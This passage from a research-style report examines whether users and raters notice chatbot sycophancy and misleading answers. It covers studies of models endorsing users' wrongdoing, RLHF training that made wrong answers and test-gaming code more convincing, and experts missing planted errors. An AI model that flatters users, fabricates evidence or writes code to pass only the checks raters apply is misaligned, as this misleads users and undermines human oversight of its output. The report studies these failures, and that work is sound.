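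The chats were also short, averaging 5.8 minutes, so users had little time to notice repetition, which is a strong clue to flattery. A regular user who changes their mind over several months might notice the chatbot changing with them, even if it never pays a compliment. Or a long run of calm agreement could build trust that the chatbot hasn't earned. Researchers can't tell from one conversation which of these would happen.

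Sun and Wang note that their neutral chatbots were also more formal, so formality may explain part of the result. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, 4.97 against 4.81. A reversal from such a small difference could mean that people are very sensitive to tone, or that chance played a part. The finding is plausible and fits with that of Rehani and colleagues, but it needs repeating on other topics.

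### Users who notice and do not object

Users who recognise flattery will only report it if they mind it, and many don't. Caddy (2026) finds the constant praise annoying but met users who love it, including the one quoted in the title, *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*. In the Reddit posts, Noshin and colleagues counted positive sentiment towards sycophancy and similar behaviour in 9.96% of the discussion and negative sentiment in 9.46%. Both views clearly exist, but word counts can't show which is more common. Some of the people who valued validation were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some credited it with saving their lives.

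A friendly, agreeable tone can make some users wary and encourage others. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, interviewed students who had used chatbots to fix faulty machine-learning programs. Three of them linked an upbeat, agreeable tone with poor answers, and one would prefer a rude chatbot. Two others said that a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions.

Vennemeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which praise from computers improved people's mood and their opinion of the system even when they knew the praise was insincere. A user may therefore recognise the flattery and still give the answer a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on those ratings, the training will reinforce flattery that users had noticed.

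Satisfaction ratings may not reveal sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 398 people discuss policy questions or improve their emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The more extreme sycophantic version was instructed to agree and validate even at the expense of the facts. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, but not significantly lower either.

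This seems at odds with Yu and Rau's finding that heavy praise lowers trust. But Yu and Rau's participants read replies to conflicts that the researchers had supplied, while Naveed and Fain's were talking about their own opinions and writing. Flattery may look worse when it is aimed at somebody else. Even in Yu and Rau's study, the most effusive replies seemed warmer again when the conflict was about a personal relationship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people who could choose a style of reply preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

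Other users dislike the flattery but deal with it themselves. In the posts that Noshin and colleagues read, some people wrote custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and some moved to another chatbot. One had learned to skip past the compliments to the content. All of them recognised the fault, but their workarounds gave them less reason to complain.

Some users complain when a chatbot becomes less warm. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025. In the week after the release, 552 posts on r/ChatGPT, or 11.3% of the total, expressed dissatisfaction with the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control (*Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying users (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). When the company announced early in 2026 that it would also withdraw GPT-4o from outside developers, users campaigned under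 the tag #keep4o and called its successors "cold" and "robotic" (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

Users missed GPT-4o for reasons besides flattery. They complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built up with the old one. But warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice, and some of these users were asking for the same manner that others on the forum had learned to skip over.

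## Agreement that users take for honest advice

A visitor to a park could find no bins, left the group's rubbish bags on a branch, and asked Reddit whether this was wrong. The human reply was yes, because people should take their rubbish home if a park has no bins. GPT-4o sided with the visitor and called the intention to clean up "commendable". Most outsiders would see the problem with that answer without special knowledge, which makes this third-party-visible gaming. But the visitor had searched for a bin and probably thought the branch was a fair compromise, so GPT-4o's agreement could pass for an honest second opinion, especially as it was calm and lacked the gushing tone that makes people suspicious of flattery.

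The exchange comes from a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the final version, published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure how often chatbots side with users and how this affects those users.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. A language model then judged whether each reply from the tested models endorsed what the user had done.

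The headline result, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rates, listed in the preprint, range from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 points higher than the human rate and more than twice as high. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models sided with the user in 51% of those cases, and they also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

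These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which on the advice questions were 57–86% of each model's replies and 69% of the human ones. Explicit endorsements made up 12% of all human replies, 18% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's and 39% of GPT-5's, while two small models were at about the human level. The tendency is still clear in most models, but a typical reply didn't openly take the user's side. The tests date from March to August 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

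In the preprint, two trained undergraduates labelled a sample of the exchanges. They agreed 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.67) when they only had to separate explicit endorsement from rejection, but 49% of the time (a kappa of 0.31) when they also had to separate implicit endorsement from neutrality. This suggests that outsiders can see when a chatbot openly takes the user's side, but often disagree about whether a reply that simply answers the question also endorses the plan behind it. Quiet acceptance of a premise, like the baker's renewal rate, may therefore be harder for a friend to spot than the term "third-party-visible" suggests.

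### Why the person asking has less to go on

When people already think they are right, an answer that agrees with them gives them little evidence of sycophancy. A short calculation with made-up numbers shows how little.

Suppose an honest adviser agrees with 90% of users who are right and 30% of users who are wrong, while a sycophantic adviser agrees with 95% of both groups. A user and a friend both start out thinking a chatbot is equally likely to be either kind. The user is 90% sure of being right, while the friend puts the chance at 20%.

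The user expects an honest adviser to agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. A sycophant would agree 95% of the time, so when the chatbot agrees, the user's suspicion that it is a sycophant rises only from 50% to 53%. The friend expects an honest adviser to agree just 42% of the time, so the same answer raises the friend's suspicion to 69%. After five such answers on separate matters, the user's suspicion would be 65% and the friend's 98%, though both reasoned correctly from their beliefs. Users notice repeated flattery quickly because few people think all their questions are excellent. They are slower to notice repeated agreement about their quarrels because many people think they are usually right in them.

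The answer also affects the user's confidence. If the adviser is honest, its agreement justifies moving from 90% to 96% sure. A sycophant's agreement isn't evidence, but a user who can't tell a sycophant from an honest adviser will become more confident anyway. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that such agreement is a distinctive risk to how people come to see the world.

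A second answer would help users notice this agreement much more than a closer reading of the first. One benchmark that Naveed and Fain used contains pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. If a model tells both narrators that they were not at fault, its verdict depends on who is asking. Users could run this test themselves by writing out the other person's version, but somebody who feels wronged is unlikely to think of it.

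The text of a sycophantic answer may not prompt users to question it. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, a sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. An outsider would probably notice that the reply never mentions how the lie affected her.

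### Two chatbots with fixed verdicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the community had judged in the wrong, and read a reply that either took the poster's side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed ratings on seven-point scales.

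| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Written scenario, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who received sycophantic replies were also more satisfied than the others. They rated the replies' quality about 9–15% higher, trusted the adviser's competence 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to come back. A developer could not tell from these ratings that the advice was one-sided.

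Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison had no neutral chatbot. In the live chats, they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the preference for the first may therefore be dislike of the second. The study also deliberately used real conflicts that were ambiguous, so the approving chatbot may sometimes have been right. However, its behaviour was realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's.

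Stanford's account adds that participants found both types of AI objective at the same rate, and that this suggests they couldn't tell when a chatbot was too agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. Participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI, and a language model checked whether they had called it objective, fair or unbiased. In the preprint, 7% had done so after sycophantic advice and 8% after non-sycophantic advice, which is not a statistically significant difference. More than nine in ten people in each group didn't mention the subject, so their opinion on it is unknown. Cheng and colleagues describe the analysis as limited and exploratory.

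The result is still informative because neither of the live chatbots was objective. Each chatbot's verdict was fixed before the user typed anything. People who praised a chatbot's fairness had mistaken this fixed verdict for a judgement of their case, and they did so about as often when the verdict went against them. In the experiment with human and AI labels, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also swayed more by its agreement.

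Tone mattered here much as it did in Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, where agreement seemed more genuine without compliments. In the first scenario experiment, half of the replies were warm and personal and half were machine-like. The preprint's estimates imply that taking the writer's side raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like, and by almost nothing when it was warm. Warmth did not significantly affect how much the reply changed people's view of who was right. A friendly tone may therefore reduce people's trust in an answer that sides with them without making the answer less persuasive.

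These scenario experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that outsiders see what the user misses. The participants were judging somebody else's conflict, although from that person's point of view, and the reply shifted their judgments about twice as much as it did for people discussing their own conflicts. Both kinds of reply took a side, so the design can't show whether approval or disapproval caused most of the effect. The Redditors who condemned the original posters had read the same kind of one-sided story, but no chatbot had given them its verdict first. A friend who is shown a transcript is probably most useful before reading the chatbot's answer.

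### Novices whose mistakes a chatbot confirmed

Personal quarrels have no agreed right answer, so it's hard to say how much the agreement harmed anyone. Bo and colleagues measured the harm on a task whose results can be checked. They gave 24 undergraduates two short machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and 10–15 minutes to improve each program with a chatbot's help. The students knew the basics but were not experts.

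Every student used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. In both cases, a separate model read the student's messages and gave the chatbot a note of any misconceptions, so the two chatbots had the same information. The only difference was that one had instructions to be sycophantic. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct the misconceptions listed in the note without being told to.

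Students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all the errors when they used the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the more sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

Students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates and relied on both about equally. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent significantly more of their time acting on irrelevant or wrong advice. One student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." That student had asked a question based on a misconception, received code that confirmed it, and spent several turns trying to get the irrelevant code to run.

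Before and after each task, the students also rated how confident they were in 12 statements about the program. Only the less sycophantic chatbot weakened their false beliefs, though the number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots. The effect on confidence was much smaller among frequent chatbot users.

Despite all this, the students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They did credit the less sycophantic one with more alternative ideas and a greater improvement to the program, so they had some sense that one session had gone better. But several blamed themselves for the worse session, which gave them no reason to complain about the chatbot. One thought their questions were irrelevant or uninformed, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions.

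In the final interview, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the two.

| What the student noticed | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A difference related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness | 7 | 29% |
| Another difference, such as formatting, tone or depth | 5 | 21% |
| No difference | 12 | 50% |

The paper's figure of 71% who did not notice the sycophancy combines the last two rows (17 of 24). Its introduction describes all 17 as having detected no differences between the chatbots, but that is true of only 12 of them.

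The 29% is the useful figure for the recognition rate r. It is imprecise, since the 95% interval for 24 students runs from about 15% to 49%. It is probably also too high for everyday use, because these students used two chatbots in a row and a researcher asked them to compare the two, whereas most users see one answer and nobody asks them about it. On the other hand, a regular user has months to notice a pattern, and these students had less than half an hour.

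Knowing about sycophancy in general did not seem to help students much in spotting it. In the interviews, 12 students described real chatbots that had contradicted themselves to agree with the user. Only 4 of those 12 had spotted sycophancy in the experiment, compared with 3 of the other 12. Neither knowledge of machine learning nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who noticed. All the students were novices, though, so the study doesn't show how professionals would have done.

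An outside annotator with machine-learning expertise did much better. The annotator compared pairs of replies to mistaken questions without knowing which chatbot had written which, and found the sycophantic chatbot's reply more validating in 77% of pairs and the less sycophantic chatbot's in 3%. The annotator also judged the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate in 83%. Seeing both replies side by side and having no stake in the question helped. The annotator's expertise matters mainly for judging accuracy, because it takes some training to see that the student was wrong, while almost anyone could see which reply agreed with the student more.

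Naveed and Fain's participants likewise gave similar ratings to two very different chatbots. On a test of factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing back, the ordinary version was right 59.6% of the time and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. The participants were not discussing those questions, though, so they may never have seen the errors. The result shows how little a satisfied user can know about the rest of a chatbot's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of what people overlook in the answers they read.

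### Telling users in advance

A warning should help users who miss sycophancy because it doesn't occur to them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and the chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also stated that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

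The mild label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16–0.18 and the intention to return by 0.11–0.15. These effects are statistically significant but very small. A randomly chosen warned participant would rate the chatbot as less objective than a randomly chosen unwarned one only about 53% of the time. The banner described exactly what to look for, in a conversation where it was happening, but most participants seem to have judged the chatbot much as they would have without it.

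The warnings did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The paper concludes that labels shift perceptions without reducing influence, which is a little too strong for belief in being right. The explicit warnings lowered that belief by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having, and the 95% intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so an effect of that size remains possible. For willingness to make amends, the evidence against a worthwhile effect is firmer for the harshest label, whose interval allows an improvement of at most 0.09. The study shows that a generic warning does little to either perception or influence, and leaves open whether warnings affect the two differently.

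The warning-label paper cites two findings which suggest that sycophancy can influence people even when they know about it. In one, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI can cause in political discussions. In the other, flattery between people still influenced behaviour when the person being flattered recognised it as insincere.

Ibrahim and Cheng's team offer several explanations for why warnings have little effect. People tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Sycophancy may also work by making users feel understood, and none of the labels reduced that feeling. The calculation above suggests a simpler reason. A warning makes users more suspicious of chatbots in general, but a user who is 90% sure of being right will still expect an honest adviser to agree, so the chatbot's agreement looks fine.

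### Whether users knowingly choose support

One could argue that these users are not being fooled. People who complain to a friend about a relative often want sympathy, know they are getting it, and would be annoyed if the friend judged who was right. If chatbot users are doing the same, their approval measures whether they got what they wanted, and it would be a mistake to call the result gaming.

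Users in two experiments could apparently tell comfort from advice, and many chose comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot in short, unlabelled conversations. The 54.6% who preferred the sycophantic chatbot tended to value feeling understood, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment, 391 people rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but no higher for practical information.

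The same 391 people also rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. In a separate three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral one. When Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in their conflict, 75% of those with the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the approving one. Someone who had discounted the agreement as mere sympathy would have had no reason to change their mind about who owed whom an apology.

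The size of that change is uncertain, again because there was no neutral version for comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare sycophantic with neutral chatbots in a further experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot also did not feel significantly more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. A chatbot that simply doesn't object may have much the same effect as one that agrees, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot may also have caused most of the difference in their experiments, by talking people out of a view they already held.

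Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford's news service that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that this is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Most of these results fit that distinction. Users can see that an answer is supportive without knowing that it would have been just as supportive if they had behaved worse. This hardly matters to someone who only wanted sympathy, and it seems fair not to count such cases as gaming. But the users in these studies had often asked whether they were in the wrong, and a chatbot that would have sided with them regardless hasn't answered that question.

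The harm is easy to exaggerate. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings with advice from an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, in that it used flattering language and favoured considerations that supported the user's first leaning. Yet its advice moved people away from their first leanings on average, contrary to what most of the experts in a survey had predicted. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally mattered more than the sycophancy. Participants also did not prefer greater sycophancy, which seems to conflict with the higher ratings that Cheng and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Schwardmann compared degrees of sycophancy in advice that also informed people, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared approval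 with disapproval.

This is reassuring about ordinary advice, but it makes the gaming harder for users to notice. Someone whose decision improved after a slanted answer has good reason to be pleased with it. To find the fault, they would have to know how much better the decision would have been with an answer that was fair to the other side, which they never saw.

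## Wrong analysis that only an expert can recognise

A friend can question the baker's assumption that nine in ten subscribers will renew, but only someone who knows accounting can see that the profit forecast counts income too early. Rereading the answer or showing it to more friends won't help the baker find the fault if none of them knows accounting.

### How approval can make errors more convincing

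Raters usually approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, so training on approval tends to make a model more accurate. The errors raters notice disappear faster than the ones they miss, so the missed ones make up a larger share of those that remain.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a model's answers to accounting questions are correct, 40% are wrong and clumsy, and 10% are wrong but polished. Raters can't tell the polished errors from correct answers, so they approve both equally often. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), as in the idealised version of RLHF described earlier. Here the score is the approval rate and β = 5.

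| Kind of answer | Approval rate | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong but polished | 80% | 10% | 16% |

The model now makes errors in 21% of its answers, down from 50%, but raters approve 68% of those errors, up from 40%. Out of every 100 answers, the errors that raters reject fall from 30 to about 7, while the errors they approve fall only from 20 to about 14. A developer who judged progress by complaints would see them drop by more than three quarters, although unnoticed errors had fallen by less than a third.

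The problem is worse if the model cannot find the right answer or raters cannot recognise it. Only polish can then raise approval, so training makes the answers more polished without changing their accuracy.

### Raters with too little time to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they call the first systematic study of the problem. In most earlier experiments, researchers deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that stood for ordinary human approval, and tested how well people could judge its answers before and after training.

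In one task, a small language model answered two-choice questions about a long passage and argued for the answers it picked. Earlier readers with no time limit had settled which answers were correct. Thirty-five freelance raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read, so the raters could check only parts of the text.

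In the other task, a model wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They could write their own tests and run the code.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. Passing those tests correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts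 (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

The table shows how the raters did before and after training.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers' correctness hardly changed. Raters had been little better than chance on these questions before the task-specific training, and after it they were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the increase.

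Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain why their error rate rose. The rate rose for 71–90% of individual raters, depending on the training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues had also removed applicants who were careless or who just agreed with the model, so ordinary users would probably have done worse.

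The raters' comments show how training changed the question-answering model's arguments. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but the original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics on the British and American economies, and a rater took these as proof. It also quoted real sentences from the passage selectively, and its fallacies were subtler. Its arguments were more consistent too, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

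The trained programs passed the few tests that raters wrote, even when they failed most of the benchmark's tests. On one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater tried. The trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The trained programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on testing. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

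Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness, to test whether rewarding approval was responsible. Those models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it did under the approval-based rewards. Telling gaming from plain error requires this kind of comparison, because it shows whether the fault grows more when the reward depends on raters' approval.

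Developers may not notice such a change by looking at examples, since they can be fooled in the same way as the raters. An automated detector that used a model's internal activity to spot bad programs did little better than guessing on these models, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Missing information in the experiment

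Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, the answer was no for 86–88% of them. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

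When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the model learned to answer almost every question with the same letter, A or B. It could do little better than guess and then write a good argument for its guess.

They then gave a newer model and its reward model the full passages, and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text did not fully explain the original pattern.

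The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would partly explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the published paper never mentions the restriction. They seem right that this was not a realistic way to train a model, since a developer that wanted correct answers would normally give the model the text it was being asked about.

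The criticism therefore weakens the study as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing. It doesn't affect the other half of the result, which is that raters who did have the whole passage still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. The flawed set-up also resembles some real uses of chatbots. If the baker asks about a lease without uploading it and gives the reply a thumbs-up without checking the lease, neither the answer nor the approval depends on what the lease says.

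Even when accuracy rises, the remaining errors may also become more convincing. In the invented example above, accuracy rose from 50% to 79%, but raters approved a larger share of the errors. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the 28% of answers that their improved model got wrong. They also tested only one of the three training set-ups, because each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

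They don't dispute the general risk. They think training on feedback from users has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, and that the open question is how far training on feedback from paid annotators does the same. This gives little reassurance to a developer that trains on its users' clicks.

### Business users who knew the analysis might be wrong

The raters in that experiment judged passages and puzzles that didn't matter to them. People reviewing an analysis in their own line of work might do better, especially if they expect mistakes. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested this with marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience of programming or data science. Of the 26 participants, 18 said they already used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

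In the first survey, ten professionals reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. The analyses addressed typical business questions, such as which price would maximise sales or why sales peaked on certain dates. A language model, Llama 3.1, wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results in plain English. The professionals saw only this explanation. Virk and Liu had corrected it by hand where it misdescribed the code, so it was more reliable than what a chatbot would normally provide.

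The setup also encouraged the reviewers to be critical. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. The three best reviewers would get a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. Everyone had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings.

Even so, they did not catch any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws on the final list, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. But a flaw that all ten missed could still have a true recognition rate of up to about 26%, so someone in a much larger group might notice it.

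Several of the missed flaws needed no technical knowledge to spot. When the AI looked for ways to increase sales, it only considered levels of advertising and other factors that the company had already tried. This ruled out the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before, but nobody pointed that out. Most reviewers also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the holidays, which marketing professionals know well. People with relevant experience missed both problems, which were surrounded by statistics.

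Other flaws were technical. In one task the AI compared two methods of predicting sales and chose the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. That number is the average of the squared errors, so a typical error is roughly its square root, about 11,600. The explanation left out how large weekly sales usually are, which is needed to judge whether that error is acceptable. The comparison showed only that one method was better than the other, and both could have been useless. One marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies in this kind of methodology".

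Some reviewers' objections were mistaken. One thought the AI should have used more of its data for testing the model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A developer who received that complaint about a real product would have to work out that the user was wrong.

Reviewers were better at flagging errors in the text, such as faulty logic, than at noticing omissions. For instance, nobody named any of the extra factors the AI should have added to its sales model, probably because nothing in the text pointed to them.

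Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 people and new AI responses to find out whether a clearer layout would help. They divided each explanation into distinct steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. The layout made a substantial difference for only one flaw, in which the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with the clearer layout alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed it when the alternatives were also listed.

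With groups that small, chance could explain much of the difference. The alternatives seemed to distract people on some tasks and make them think harder on others, where they found more flaws but not ones the alternatives had pointed to. Better presentation probably helps users see a simple fault buried in a paragraph, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to judge a method.

These were ordinary errors by a model from 2024, and nothing in the study shows that approval had selected for them. A newer model would make fewer of them, and the rest might be easier or harder to see. The study is most useful as a test of how well readers catch errors. The participants had a warning, a reason to look and relevant work experience, all of which a typical chatbot user may lack.

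In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well put together. If chatbot users do the same, they will check dense material less carefully, even though its errors are harder to see.

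### What experts miss

An accountant would catch the error in the bakery's forecast, but experts miss some errors even when they are told to look for them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system of the same name that scores teaching videos on matters such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos, first alone and then with the system's scores and reasons. They were told that the system could be wrong and that they should verify its output.

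The researchers had secretly altered some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis, dropping any that someone couldn't identify from the video alone. An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with the altered score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
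| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

Experts missed 45% of four-point errors, which turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse. Overall, they caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

Experts also disagreed with 10% of the system's scores that were about right. Because most answers in ordinary use may be fine, mistaken objections could outnumber correct ones. If one answer in 20 were wrong and experts flagged answers at these rates, only about 19% of their objections would concern a real error, so even expert complaints would need checking.

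A planted score is not the same as a wrong analysis, because teaching quality is partly a matter of judgement. The experts' scores agreed only moderately before they saw the system's, and a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments decided the correct scores. Some of the misses may therefore have been reasonable differences of opinion, which would make experts look worse than they are. But dropping the errors that needed outside knowledge made the test easier.

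In a clearer example, the narrator of one video said that cells copy their DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells actually copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake.

If each expert had an independent 44% chance of catching an error, all 12 would miss it only about once in a thousand times. All 12 missed this one because they had the same gap in their knowledge. They were experienced teachers, but the videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and few people are expert in all four. Expertise helps people catch an error only if it covers the error's subject, which limits how much a large user base gains from having many experts.

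The worked example earlier in this report assumed that 10% of users who checked a wrong analysis would recognise the fault. Both studies found higher rates: the raters in Wen and colleagues' study rejected 30–52% of wrong answers after training, and the EduPanel experts caught 44% of planted errors. At a recognition rate of 50%, the developer would receive 25 reports a day instead of 5. That is still slightly below the 30 needed to set off the alarm, but the number of users would have to grow by only 44%, instead of 36-fold, to set it off.

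Ordinary users who check an answer probably recognise wrong analysis well below 50% of the time. A rater who guesses between two answers will reject half of the wrong ones without recognising anything, so rejecting 30–35% of wrong answers, as the question-answering raters did after training, is no evidence of skill. Someone who rejects an answer by luck also can't tell the developer what was wrong with it. These rates apply only to people who check, and the worked example assumed that 5% of users do.

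### Errors and misleading reports from recent models

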